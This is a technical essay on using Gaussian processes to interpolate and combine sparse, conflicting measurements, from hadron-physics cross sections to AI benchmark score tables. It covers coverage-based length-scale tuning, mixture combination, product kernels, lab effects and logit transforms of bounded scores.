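$M(c,\boldsymbol{\ell})$ is the share of data points within $c$ standard deviations of the fit when the length scales are $\boldsymbol{\ell}$. The share expected from a Gaussian, $P(c)$, is 50% for $c=0.67$, 68.3% for $c=1$ and 95% for $c=1.96$. Length scales that are too short make $M$ too high, and ones that are too long make it too low.

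The code searches for good length scales with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that spends more time where the loss is low. It runs several chains and stops when their results agree and their statistics have settled. Quite different length scales can give similar coverage, so the code also groups the samples into clusters and looks for peaks in their density. A search that follows the slope of the loss would work poorly because, with 16 data points, $M$ can change only in steps of 6.25 percentage points. The loss is therefore flat almost everywhere, with jumps between the flat regions.

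Finally, the code predicts only inside the convex hull of the data. For measurements plotted by energy and angle, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. The code has this limit because the GP interpolated well in tests but extrapolated badly. A point inside the hull can still be far from any data, because the hull can contain large gaps. If capability were one of the coordinates, the limit would also prevent predictions for an AI model stronger than any in the table.

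### What the coverage loss measures

A weakness of the loss is that it counts the same points the GP was fitted to. Suppose the true quantity is constant and 25 measurements each have an error of 1. The best fit is their average, with an error of 0.2. Only about 16% of the measurements should fall within 0.2 of that average, but the loss has a target of 68.3%. A shorter length scale would bend the curve towards the points and widen its error bars, so it could get a better loss even though it is wrong.

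This calculation uses the GP's uncertainty about the true curve, as Ferguson does when testing coverage on artificial data. When data are sparse, adding the measurement noise to the error bars makes too many measurements fall inside them, rather than too few, because each measurement has already pulled the curve towards itself.

The loss also does not depend on where the misses occur. Ten neighbouring points that all lie above the curve count the same as ten points scattered on both sides, although the first pattern suggests the curve is too stiff.

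The search does not produce the usual posterior over length scales, although Ferguson and colleagues describe it as Bayesian inference. A posterior would weight each length scale by its prior probability and by how probable it makes the data. The coverage loss isn't a probability and has no natural scale. Doubling the loss would leave the best length scale unchanged but narrow the spread of the samples, so the spread doesn't show how well the data determine the length scale.

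Fowlie and Li (2023), in *Modeling the R-ratio and hadronic contributions to g-2*, average their predictions over a posterior for the hyperparameters. Values that explain the data better get more weight, and uncertainty about the length scale widens the final error bars. With or without a posterior, physicists commonly set hyperparameters using the same data they fit. Schnabel (2018), in *Estimating model bias over the complete nuclide chart with sparse Gaussian processes*, considers it better in principle to choose them without that data, but notes that scarce data often make this impractical.

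The coverage loss may still give good intervals in practice, even without a strong theoretical basis, and the standard method had failed on sparse data. Checking whether it does requires tests in which the true values are known.

### The test on artificial data

Ferguson and colleagues generated 100 artificial surfaces modelled on polarisation observables. Each has the form

$$f(E,\cos\theta)=\sum_{l=0}^{3}c_l\,g_l(E)\,P_l(\cos\theta),$$

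where $c_l$ is a number between −1 and 1, $g_l$ is a bell curve in energy with its own centre and width, and $P_l$ is a Legendre polynomial. Legendre polynomials are a standard set of curves for describing how a quantity varies with angle. Twelve numbers determine each surface. The simulated experiment measured it at four energies, with 4 to 10 points at each, so the GP had only 16 to 40 points to work with.

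The noise came from counting events. Ferguson describes a simulated detector that records $N_+$ events of one kind and $N_-$ of another, and the measured value is $(N_+-N_-)/(N_++N_-)$. The expected total is between 200 and 1,000 events, so the errors are about 0.03 to 0.07 when the true value is near zero.

They then compared the GP's predictions at randomly chosen points with the true surface. The April talk and the May paper report slightly different results.

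| Interval around the prediction | Expected coverage | April 2025 talk | May 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.67 standard deviations | 50% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| ±1 standard deviation | 68.3% | 74.4% | 73.1% |
| ±1.96 standard deviations | 95% | 95.9% | 94.4% |

The widest intervals are close to correct, but the narrower ones contain the truth too often. The nine-point excess at the 50% level is unlikely to be chance, because the sampling error would be only about 1.6 points even if each surface provided just ten independent checks. Rescaling all the error bars by the same factor wouldn't fix this. Shrinking them by 18% would bring the 50% intervals to about the right coverage but reduce coverage of the 95% intervals to roughly 90%. Length scales that are too short would tend to widen the error bars between measurements, so the weakness of the loss may be part of the explanation.

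This result is good enough for many purposes. A theorist who mainly needs 95% intervals would get coverage close to 95% from a few dozen points. But the figures are averages over 100 surfaces, so coverage may be poor on some of them.

In a second test, Ferguson checked whether GP predictions could replace data in a later fit. He fitted the formula for the surface twice, once to the original points and once to an equal number of points from the GP, and compared the 12 fitted parameters with their true values. Errors divided by their stated uncertainties should have a variance of 1. The variances ranged from 0.73 to 1.01 for the original data and from 0.73 to 1.05 for the GP points. Replacing the data did almost no harm, but the test didn't cover drawing many more GP points than there were measurements.

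The test also left out the main difficulty in combining sources, which is that all of an experiment's readings can be too high or too low together. The artificial errors were all independent. Suppose 20 readings of a constant each have a random error of 0.045, and all 20 also share an offset with a standard deviation of 0.045. A GP that accounts only for the random errors would estimate the error of the average as 0.01, and its 68.3% interval would contain the true value about 17% of the time.

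Such offsets occur in hadron physics. Anisovich and colleagues let their fit rescale each experiment's data by an overall factor, which came out at 0.95 for one experiment and between 0.99 and 1.01 for the others. The cross sections still disagreed by more than their errors allowed. Since nobody knew which experiment was at fault, the team added an extra error to every experiment's data, rising from 1% at the lowest energies to 9% at the highest.

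### Seven experiments that disagree

Ferguson and colleagues also looked at real experiments that conflict. In the reaction K⁻p → K̄⁰n, a negative kaon hits a proton and the two become a neutral antikaon and a neutron. Seven experiments published between 1962 and 1983 measured its cross section, and their results differ noticeably, especially at low energy. According to Ferguson's slides, the group first tried one GP on all the data and then fitted a separate GP to each experiment. So when the experiments disagreed, they did not use the joint GP, which would have weighted the experiments automatically.

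To combine the seven fits, they treat each prediction at a given energy as a Gaussian with an area of 1, add the Gaussians and rescale the total. At an energy that all seven cover, this gives

$$p(y\mid E)=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7}\mathcal{N}\big(y;\,\mu_k(E),\,\sigma_k^2(E)\big),$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the prediction and standard deviation from experiment $k$. Repeating this at every energy produces a probability surface, which has two ridges at low energies. Ferguson and colleagues point out that an ordinary least-squares fit would probably run between the ridges, through values that few of the experiments support. This is a real advantage over a single GP with fixed hyperparameters, which would hide the conflict.

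But the $1/7$ is a weight, and nobody estimated it from the data. Ferguson and colleagues write that an uncertain fit contributes less because its Gaussian is lower. The Gaussian is also wider, however, so the fit still has one-seventh of the total probability. The formula amounts to assuming that exactly one experiment is right and that each is equally likely to be right.

Particle physicists have another way to handle conflicting measurements. *Tensions in $e^+e^-\to\pi^+\pi^-(\gamma)$ measurements* (2023) combines experiments that disagree about how often colliding electrons and positrons produce a pair of pions. It calculates a weight for each data set at each energy and enlarges the combined error where the sets conflict. A common method, mentioned in Fowlie and Li's review of such methods, scales the error according to the local $\chi^2$. The table compares three rules on invented pairs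 of benchmark scores with standard errors. For the mixture, it gives the mean and standard deviation of the whole distribution.

| Two reported scores | Inverse-variance average | Same average with rescaled error | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 and 60 ± 3 | 60 ± 2.1 | 60 ± 2.1 | 60 ± 3 |
| 55 ± 3 and 65 ± 3 | 60 ± 2.1 | 60 ± 5 | 60 ± 5.8, with two peaks |
| 60 ± 3 and 60 ± 30 | 60 ± 3.0 | 60 ± 3.0 | 60 ± 21 |

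The mixture gains no precision when two sources agree, and a nearly worthless source makes its answer much worse. It does better in the middle row, where it shows that the evidence supports two separate values. Anthropic's and Epoch's conflicting GPQA Diamond scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet look like that case, unless both are right because the settings differed.

The surface also loses information by treating each energy separately. If a calibration error makes an experiment's result too high at one energy, its results are likely to be too high at neighbouring energies as well. Suppose two experiments differ by a constant amount at ten energies. If one of them is right, the true curve follows either the higher results at all ten energies or the lower results at all ten. But if a later fit multiplies the ten probabilities as though they were independent, it treats all 1,024 combinations of high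 and low as equally plausible, including curves that jump back and forth between the ridges. This could affect the result when theorists use these surfaces to compare models, as Ferguson hopes they will.

Physicists can also test whether sources agree before combining them. In *Reconstructing the Universe*, Keeley, Shafieloo and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of measuring cosmic distances, one based on 1,048 exploding stars and the other on the clustering of galaxies. They fitted a GP to one data set, then used the resulting curve as the mean function of a second GP fitted to the other. The second GP's amplitude $\sigma_f$ measures how far the data depart from that curve. They also swapped the data sets and repeated the test. Both results were consistent with $\sigma_f=0$, so the test found no conflict in how distance changes with redshift. The test couldn't compare the overall distance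 scale, because neither data set fixes that scale.

Keeley and colleagues warn that combining data sets with an unrecognised systematic difference gives inaccurate results with artificially small uncertainties. An analyst could run a similar test on AI benchmarks, using independent testers' scores as the mean function for developers' scores. This would detect a difference between the two groups, but it wouldn't show which group was right.

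### Choices that still act as weights

When the experiments agree, the user still sets some of the weighting by choosing how finely to sample each GP. Predictions at nearby points share errors because they depend on the same measurements. The GP formulas give the covariance of these errors, but the file format that Ecosyste.ms describes has columns for the value and its error and none for the covariance.

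Suppose two observables are constant, one with 400 measurements and the other with 25, and every measurement has an error of 0.1. Their averages have errors of 0.005 and 0.02, so the first should get 16 times as much weight as the second. If someone draws 100 points from each fitted GP and treats them as independent, a later fit will give errors of 0.0005 and 0.002. These are ten times too small, though the ratio of the weights is still 16 to 1. Drawing 400 points instead of 100 from the second GP would reduce that ratio to 4 to 1, so changing the grid spacing would change the weights without any new data.

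Fowlie and Li work through a similar case. Fitting a flat line to $n$ readings, each with error $\sigma$, reduces the error at every point to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. But the fitted values are now fully correlated, so the error of their sum is $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$, the same as before the fit. Smoothing makes each point look more precise without adding information about the total. A later fit that uses the full covariance matrix accounts for this correlation, so extra grid points add almost no weight.

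Equal grids also don't give small data sets more influence. In the example, the larger set keeps its 16-to-1 advantage because its GP has smaller error bars. This ratio is right if the errors and the theoretical model are correct. But Anisovich and colleagues introduced weights because an unweighted fit could neglect important observables with few measurements. A physicist who wants those observables to count for more still has to choose by how much.

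Combining experiments with unequal numbers of points doesn't necessarily require a GP. In *New BaBar studies of high-order radiation and the new landscape* (2024), physicists interpolate each experiment's cross sections onto the same fine bins, then average the experiments with weights that account for differences in bin size and point spacing. They also track correlated errors within and between experiments.

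Shared errors can matter more than the choice of interpolation method. Fowlie and Li used a more flexible GP on 859 measurements of electron–positron collisions to calculate a contribution to the muon's magnetism. They combined each point's random and systematic errors into one error, treated it as independent of the errors at other points, and obtained 636.34 ± 0.83 in units of $10^{-10}$. A simple sum over the data without a GP gave 637.73 ± 0.84. An earlier analysis by specialists gave 638.59 ± 2.35, an error almost three times as large. Fowlie and Li attribute the larger error to different data and a different treatment of systematic errors, and say that a competitive estimate would have to model the correlations between those errors carefully.

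A GP can include shared errors in its noise matrix $\Sigma$. *Inclusive $\bar B_s\mapsto X_{\bar sc} \ell \bar \nu$ decays from lattice QCD* (2026) does this for computer simulations of particle decays, with a full covariance matrix for both statistical and systematic errors. Ferguson and colleagues' code accepts only one error per measurement, so its users can't enter shared errors even when they have them. Schneider and colleagues note that systematic errors are usually available only for recent data sets, and that no group doing this kind of fit has yet rigorously carried the full covariances through to its results.

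## Measuring similarity between models and between benchmarks

The physicists' kernel uses distances in energy and angle. No such distance exists between GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, or between a Claude model and a Gemini model, so a GP for score tables needs another measure of similarity.

Analysts can describe models and benchmarks by known features, such as release dates and text descriptions. They can also use the scores to learn a position for each model and benchmark on unobserved axes. A third option is to estimate directly from past scores how strongly each pair of benchmarks varies together.

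### Known features

Release date is the easiest feature to find, but it is a poor guide to similarity. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 less than a month after o3-mini in early 2025. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 2.29 for o3-mini at high reasoning effort and 2.09 for GPT-4.5, so the later model is weaker by more than a third of a year's progress at the frontier. Training compute should track capability more closely, but developers of closed models rarely publish it, and compute alone can't distinguish a coding specialist from a generalist.

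The obvious feature for comparing benchmarks is a written description. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from research papers, paired each with a description of the task and test setup that left out the benchmark's name, and tried to predict the scores from the descriptions. For results from 2025, always guessing the average score gave a mean error of 23.0 points. Converting the descriptions into vectors and averaging the scores of the nearest neighbours reduced the error only to 21.2. GPT-5 did better by reading the descriptions and reasoning about them, but its mean error was still 14.8 points.

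This result weakens the case for a kernel based on the distance between descriptions. However, the test was about how hard a benchmark is, which is slightly different from the correlation between benchmarks that a kernel needs. Two benchmarks that differ by 40 points in difficulty can still correlate strongly if they put all models in the same order.

ProEval, Google DeepMind's GP method for testing models with fewer questions, offers a more direct comparison. Huang and colleagues built its kernel either from the text of the questions or from other models' results on them. They estimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate on nine benchmarks after testing it on 1% of the questions. On average, the estimates were off by 1.5 percentage points with other models' results, 7.3 with text features tuned on past results and 10.6 with untuned text. Simply testing a random 1% gave an average error of 6.7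 points. Text has the advantage of being available before anyone has run the benchmark, and in that situation the untuned text kernel beat random sampling on six of the nine.

### A product of two kernels

A score belongs to a model and a benchmark at once, so the kernel has to compare two pairs. The usual construction multiplies a kernel for models by a kernel for benchmarks:

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(m,b),\,f(m',b')\big)=k_{\text{model}}(m,m')\times k_{\text{benchmark}}(b,b').$$

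Here $f(m,b)$ is model $m$'s true performance on benchmark $b$, on a standardised scale. The covariance is high only if both the models and the benchmarks are similar.

Suppose a developer has run a new model on benchmark A but not on B, and has run its predecessor on both. The benchmarks correlate 0.8 and the models 0.6. Leaving out noise, the GP's estimate is

$$\hat f(\text{new},B)=0.8\,f(\text{new},A)+0.6\,\big[f(\text{old},B)-0.8\,f(\text{old},A)\big].$$

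The first term is the prediction from the new model's own score on A. The bracket is the old model's score on B minus the same kind of prediction for that model, and the estimate adds 60% of this difference. If the new model scores 1 on A, and the old one scored 0.5 on A and 1 on B, the estimate is 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.16. Without the old model's scores, it would be 0.8. Including them also reduces the variance from 0.36 to 0.23.

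A product kernel builds a large covariance matrix from two smaller ones, one for models and one for benchmarks. The table from Zeng and Papailiopoulos has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, so a covariance matrix for all 11,172 cells would have about 125 million entries, while the two smaller matrices have fewer than 25,000 between them. The usual computational shortcut for such products requires a score in every cell, but Lin's (2025) Cambridge dissertation, *Scalable Gaussian Processes*, extends it to tables with gaps and to data sets of up to five million examples. Only about 2,600 cells of the benchmark table hold scores, which is few enough to use the ordinary formulas.

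A product kernel assumes the same correlation between two benchmarks for every model, and the same similarity between two models on every benchmark. It therefore can't describe two models that are nearly interchangeable at coding but quite different at mathematics. A sum of several product kernels can, but it has more hyperparameters.

### Learned positions and matrix factorisation

When no useful features exist, the scores themselves can supply positions. Give each model $m$ a list of $r$ numbers, $\mathbf{u}_m$, for its strengths, and each benchmark $b$ a list $\mathbf{v}_b$ for how much it rewards each strength. Performance is the sum of the products:

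$$f(m,b)=\mathbf{u}_m^{\top}\mathbf{v}_b=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{mi}\,v_{bi}.$$

Recommender systems use this method, called matrix factorisation, to predict how a viewer would rate a film. In the probabilistic version, the unknown strengths have Gaussian priors. If they are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the benchmark lists are fixed, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(m,b),f(m',b')\big)=\begin{cases}\mathbf{v}_b^{\top}\mathbf{v}_{b'} & \text{if } m=m',\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

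This is a product kernel. Its model part is 1 for a model with itself and 0 for two different models, and its benchmark part is a linear kernel of rank $r$. To let the strengths of similar models correlate, we can replace the ones and zeros with a general $k_{\text{model}}$. The match is exact only while one set of lists is fixed. If both sets are uncertain, $f$ is a sum of products of Gaussians, which is not Gaussian, and the posterior no longer has a simple formula.

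The correlation between two benchmarks is the cosine of the angle between their lists, so a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. With $r=1$, each list is a single number, so true performance on any two benchmarks correlates +1 or −1, and all other variation has to be noise. The capability index of Ho and colleagues is an example, passing one number per model through an S-curve. The axes need not mean anything, because rotating all the lists together leaves every predicted score unchanged.

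A few components capture most of the variation in real tables of benchmark results. Smola found that explaining 90% of the variance takes 2 components for the 57 subjects of MMLU, 6 for 56 tasks for text-embedding models (which convert text into vectors), and 8 for 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards.

### A flexible curve for each benchmark

A different extension keeps a single ability per model and relaxes the S-curve. Duck-Mayr, Garnett and Montgomery (2020), in *GPIRT*, did this for yes-or-no data such as answers to test questions. In their model, the probability that respondent $j$ answers item $i$ positively is

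$$\Pr(y_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big(f_i(\theta_j)\big),\qquad f_i\sim\mathcal{GP}(\mu,K),\qquad K(\theta,\theta')=\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta')^2\big),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the respondent's unknown ability, $f_i$ is a smooth curve for the item, and $\sigma$ turns the curve's value into a probability. With a linear mean and a linear kernel, the curves become straight lines and the standard two-parameter model returns. With the kernel shown, a curve can level off early or rise and then fall. The fitting procedure alternates between drawing plausible curves given the abilities and plausible abilities given the curves, so uncertainty about each feeds into the other.

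Votes in the US House of Representatives show why the shape can matter. In 2019, some bills lost votes from Republicans who found them too liberal and from left-wing Democrats who found them not liberal enough. DW-NOMINATE, a standard method for placing legislators on a left–right scale, requires support for a bill to change in only one direction along the scale. It rated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a democratic socialist, as more conservative than 86% of House Democrats, whereas GPIRT ranked her and three allies as the most liberal members of the House.

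Better placement did not lead to better predictions of hidden votes. GPIRT predicted 95.7% of them correctly and the two-parameter model 95.3%, and their fit did not differ significantly. The gain was much larger on a 40-item narcissism questionnaire, where GPIRT predicted 74% of hidden answers correctly, compared with 63% for the two-parameter model.

Flexible curves could fit the floor that guessing creates in benchmark scores and the ceiling that faulty questions create. Epoch corrects for both by rescaling. Flexible curves could also fit a benchmark on which stronger models do worse, perhaps because they refuse more often. But they need enough data, and each curve in the questionnaire test was fitted to about 1,600 answers. The 133-benchmark table has about 20 scores per benchmark, although each score already averages many answers.

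GPIRT also gives each item an independent curve, so only ability connects the items, and a model that specializes in coding still gets a single ability score. Duck-Mayr and colleagues suggest but do not test multiplying their kernel by a second kernel over item features, so that similar items would have similar curves. For a score table, that would be a product kernel with learned ability as the model's coordinate.

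### Covariances between test questions

ProEval skips the positions. Suppose $N$ other models have already answered every question on a benchmark, with $y_i(x)=1$ if model $i$ failed question $x$ and 0 if it succeeded. The kernel is the ordinary sample covariance:

$$\hat k(x,x')=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i(x)-\bar y(x)\big)\big(y_i(x')-\bar y(x')\big),$$

where $\bar y(x)$ is the share of models that failed $x$. Two questions that the same models tend to fail have a positive covariance. After the target model has answered a few questions, the GP updates its predictions for the rest, and the average over all questions is the estimated error rate.

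Huang and colleagues report that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to estimate the true error rate to within one percentage point. That range comes from testing one target model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four benchmarks, where ProEval often reached that accuracy after one or two questions. An estimate based on so few answers depends almost entirely on other models' results, so it will be good if the new model resembles those models but can be badly off otherwise.

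To address this, ProEval compares models' question-by-question results on other benchmarks, groups the models into clusters, and builds the kernel only from the target's own cluster. When the target was Gemini 2.5 Flash, clustering excluded Gemma-3-12B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the target's cluster contains fewer than three models, ProEval abstains. The choice of source models matters a great deal when there are few of them. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Huang and colleagues built the kernel from just two models at a time, and the worst pairs gave errors up to 100 times as large as the best pairs did.

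ProEval's GSM8K set has 1,319 questions, so the kernel has about 870,000 pairwise covariances, estimated from at most 15 other models. ProEval's theoretical guarantee is informative only if past models outnumber the questions. The method can still work because it needs only the benchmark average, in which many errors on single questions cancel. When filling one cell of a score table, errors don't cancel this way across benchmarks, so the savings of 8 to 65 times don't carry over. ProEval also needs complete question-level results from other models, which published score tables seldom include.

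### Covariances between benchmarks

Smola uses correlations between whole benchmarks, estimated from already tested models, to predict a new model's missing scores. Written as a product kernel, the method has a benchmark part equal to the estimated correlation matrix and a model part that treats different models as unrelated.

He tested this on 11 score tables, repeatedly hiding a tenth of the models and predicting their results. He measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the hidden scores that the predictions explain. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing each benchmark's average, and a negative value is worse than that. The table shows results for four of the 11, using five known benchmarks chosen to explain as much variance as possible. The expected $R^2$ column shows what the method would achieve if the estimated correlations were exactly right and each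 new model had all five scores.

| Score table | Models × benchmarks | Cells filled | Expected $R^2$ | Actual $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Nine leaderboards pooled | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| BenchPress, an early version of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table | 83 × 49 | 34% | 0.76 | −0.09 |

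On the other seven tables, the actual $R^2$ ranged from 0.35 to 0.85, with 0.46 for Epoch's collection.

The MMLU result is close to a best case because one leaderboard tested thousands of models on 57 subjects in the same multiple-choice format, with no gaps or competing sources. BenchPress is much closer to the problem of combining published results, since its scores come from papers, model cards and leaderboards with different settings. The predictions on BenchPress were less accurate than simply using the average, although the estimated correlations implied that they would explain three-quarters of the variance.

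Smola calls BenchPress "estimation-limited" because too few models share scores to estimate its correlations well. The pooled leaderboards also fell short of expectations, but mostly because many of the hidden models lacked scores on some of the five chosen benchmarks. Missing scores explain 0.10 of the 0.12 shortfall there, but only 0.19 of the 0.84 shortfall on BenchPress. The remainder is mainly due to error in the correlations.

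Statistical tests rejected a Gaussian distribution for all 57 MMLU subjects, all 56 embedding tasks and 60 of the 114 pooled benchmarks, where having fewer scores per benchmark made departures harder to detect. Departures from a Gaussian matter more for intervals than for point predictions. Smola reports squared error, and Huang and colleagues report the size of ProEval's errors, but neither reports how often the intervals contain the true value. Their results therefore don't show that a GP fitted to benchmark data is calibrated.

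### More correlations than scores

A table of 133 benchmarks has 133 × 132 / 2 = 8,778 pairwise correlations. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's version holds about 2,600 scores, fewer than one for every three correlations.

The number of models behind each correlation is a better guide to the difficulty. If the scores were spread evenly, an average pair of benchmarks would have about 4.6 models in common. If five models have scores on both benchmarks and the estimated correlation is 0.8, the usual 95% interval for the true correlation runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.99. With all 84 models, it would run from about 0.71 to 0.87. Real scores cluster on popular benchmarks, so some pairs have far more than five models in common and many have none.

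Statistical methods can partly fill these gaps through indirect links. If A correlates strongly with C, and C with B, then A and B probably correlate too. For sparse tables, Smola uses a method that alternates between filling in missing scores and re-estimating the correlations until the estimates settle. On BenchPress, the $R^2$ depended heavily on the details. It was −0.09 with the standard settings, 0.15 when the method stopped earlier and −0.16 when it ran longer. Estimating each correlation only from models with scores on both benchmarks gave 0.30. Smola also tested these changes with a closely related way of choosing the five benchmarks, and none made a statistically significant difference there.

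The analyst therefore also has to choose the estimator by hand, which affects the weights, and a table this small gives little basis for that choice. Smola kept his default to avoid picking an estimator after seeing the results. That is honest, but it leaves open which estimator is best for sparse tables.

$R^2$ depends heavily on how many models are used to estimate the correlations. When Smola used only a tenth of the models, $R^2$ on MMLU hardly changed, because a tenth is still more than 500 models. On the pooled leaderboards, a tenth is about a dozen models, and $R^2$ fell from 0.59 to 0.15.

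### Correlations that differ between groups of models

There may also be no single set of correlations to estimate, a problem that more data would not solve. Ho and colleagues predicted scores well overall from a single capability number for each model, with an average $R^2$ of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests place recognition, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

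A kernel shared across all models handles developer specialization badly. Coding and place recognition probably correlate positively across models, because stronger models tend to be better at both. Suppose a new Claude model scores ten points higher in coding than its other results suggest. The kernel would then raise the model's estimated score on GeoBench, which tests place recognition. If the surplus reflects Anthropic's focus on code, that estimate should stay the same or fall. The interval would also be too narrow, because the GP treats the coding score as evidence about GeoBench.

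Results for unusual models support the same conclusion. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which falls outside the main cluster in ProEval's analysis, the kernel built from other models did worse than random sampling on four of seven benchmarks. On GSM8K, its error was 11.6 points, compared with 7.6 for random sampling. When Smola hid whole families of embedding models instead of randomly chosen models, $R^2$ dropped by about 0.15 on average, and ranged from 0.32 for one developer's models to 0.87 for another's. On the MMLU subjects, the drop was only 0.02, but many fine-tuned relatives of the hidden models probably remained in the training data because their origin wasn't clear from their names.

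### Ways to reduce what the data must determine

A low-rank kernel reduces the number of unknowns. With three axes, 133 benchmarks need 396 numbers plus a noise variance each, instead of 8,778 correlations. The kernel assumes that a few broad skills explain everything benchmarks have in common, but two tests of recognising places from photographs may share a narrow skill that no other benchmark measures. If none of the three axes represents that skill, the kernel treats the shared part as independent noise in each test, and the GP counts the same evidence twice. A low-rank kernel also does not account for differences between labs unless one of the axes happens to capture them.

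The evidence for low rank as a prediction method is mixed. Smola compared his Gaussian with two standard methods for completing low-rank tables, and neither beat it on the MMLU subjects, the embedding tasks or the pooled leaderboards. On BenchPress, one of them reached 0.18, compared with 0.05 for the Gaussian given the same known benchmarks, but the difference was not significant. This is roughly consistent with a simpler structure helping most where data are scarcest, though 83 models are too few to confirm it.

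Clustering lets correlations differ between groups, but it assumes that models inside a group behave alike and that models outside it provide no useful information. This is a strong assumption, and it leaves little data in each group when the table is sparse. Dividing 84 models into four equal groups would leave an average pair of benchmarks with about one model in common per group, which is too few to estimate a correlation. Clustering also brings back hand-set weights, since every model outside the cluster gets a weight of zero. ProEval's rule of three is sensible protection against bad estimates, but it excludes the unusual models, for which a reader might most want an estimate with a wide interval.

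A gentler option adds a term for each lab:

$$f(m,b)=g(m,b)+h\big(\text{lab}(m),b\big).$$

Here $g$ has the shared kernel, and $h$ is a surplus or deficit that all of a lab's models have on benchmark $b$. Adding $h$ increases the covariance between two scores when the models come from the same lab. Predictions for labs with few models stay close to the shared prediction, while predictions for labs with many models can depart from it.

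Suppose that lab surpluses on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 5 points, and that individual models vary around their lab's surplus with a standard deviation of 6. If one model from a lab beats the shared prediction by 8 points, the estimated surplus is 8 × 25/(25 + 36) = 3.3 points. If three models beat it by an average of 8, the estimate rises to 8 × 25/(25 + 36/3) = 5.4. The two standard deviations determine how much weight the lab's record gets, so nobody has to set that weight by hand. But the standard deviations must themselves be chosen or estimated, and a table with a handful of labs contains little information about how much labs vary.

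The term also assumes that a lab's strengths persist from one model to the next. In ProEval's experiments on GSM8K, two Google models, Gemma-3-27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicted each other's error rates to within a point. Predictions based on Gemini 3 Pro, also from Google, were off by more than 7 points. A learned similarity between individual models, as in the product kernel, could treat Gemini 3 Pro differently from Google's other models, but it has many more unknowns than one surplus per lab.

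If most of the SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude models come from Anthropic, higher-than-expected scores could reflect coding skill or a favourable test setting. The lab term would absorb both effects, and no choice of kernel can separate them. Separating them requires scores for the same models from someone other than the developer.

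## Stationarity, bounded scores and models stronger than any before

A kernel that fits most labs' models can fail for a lab that specialises. It can also fail at some levels of ability, which may matter more because people most want to compare the newest and strongest models. A Gaussian process (GP) fitted to last year's models gives good weights for a new one only if scores behave the same way at the new model's level.

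Most GPs build this in as an assumption called stationarity. A process is stationary if its mean is the same everywhere and its covariance depends only on the separation of two points, not on where they lie:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)]=\mu,\qquad \operatorname{Cov}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)=k(x-x').$$

The RBF kernel with a constant mean satisfies both conditions. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-f(x'))^2\big]=2\,\big[k(0)-k(x-x')\big],$$

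so two points a given distance apart should differ by the same typical amount anywhere on the scale. In a score table, $x$ could be a model's capability or its release date. A kernel built from correlations between benchmarks has no such axis, but it assumes something similar, namely that old and new models share the same average scores and the same correlations.

### Scores near 0% and 100%

On an invented benchmark that follows the S-curve of Ho and colleagues, with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, a model with a capability of 2 scores 50%. Half a unit more capability adds 38 points, the next half unit adds 10, and the one after that adds less than 2. Raw scores on this benchmark therefore can't be stationary in capability.

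The usual fix is to analyse the logit of each score, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which undoes the S-curve. On the invented benchmark, every half unit of capability then adds 2 logits. A five-point rise from 50% to 55% is 0.20 logits, while one from 94% to 99% is 1.84. The probit transform, which uses the normal distribution in place of the S-curve, is similar but stretches the ends less. It makes the second rise about six times as large as the first, while the logit makes it nine times as large. Few tables have enough scores near the ceiling to show which transform is right.

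Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried seven transforms with twelve prediction methods. Of the 15 combinations with the lowest median error, 14 used the logit or the probit. The other had a median error of 4.66 points, compared with 4.62 for the best, so the exact choice of transform made little difference to a typical prediction.

The logit also magnifies noise near the ends of the scale. On a test with 100 questions, the sampling error is 5 points for a score of 50% and 1 point for a score of 99%. In logits, these errors become 0.2 and 1.0. Although the transform makes gains in ability more uniform, it makes noise less uniform, so the noise variances in $\Sigma$ have to differ from cell to cell. A perfect score has an infinite logit, which the analyst has to replace with a finite value. One common fix adds half a right answer and half a wrong one, which turns 100 out of 100 into 5.3 logits and 1,000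 out of 1,000 into 7.6.

### Guessing floors and faulty questions

The plain logit assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%. With a guessing floor $c$ and a ceiling $d$ set by faulty questions, the transform for a score $s$ becomes

$$\ln\frac{s-c}{d-s}.$$

On a four-option test, scores of 30% and 35% are 0.23 logits apart if the analyst ignores the 25% guessing floor and 0.77 apart if the analyst accounts for it. The ceiling matters even more for strong models. A score of 94% converts to 2.75 logits if the ceiling is 100%, 3.44 if it is 97% and 4.54 if it is 95%. If one expert thinks 3% of the questions are faulty and another thinks 5% are, their estimates of the model's ability therefore differ by 1.1 logits, the same as the difference between scoring 50% and 75%.

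Floors are fairly easy to set. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses $1/k$ for a question with $k$ options and zero for a free response. But Yi-34B-Chat's 15% on GPQA Diamond is below the floor, so its logit is undefined. Ceilings usually have to come from the data or from an audit of the questions. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) estimates a guessing rate and a ceiling for every question from models' answers. The ceiling of a column with 20 benchmark-level scores is hard to estimate until several models have reached it.

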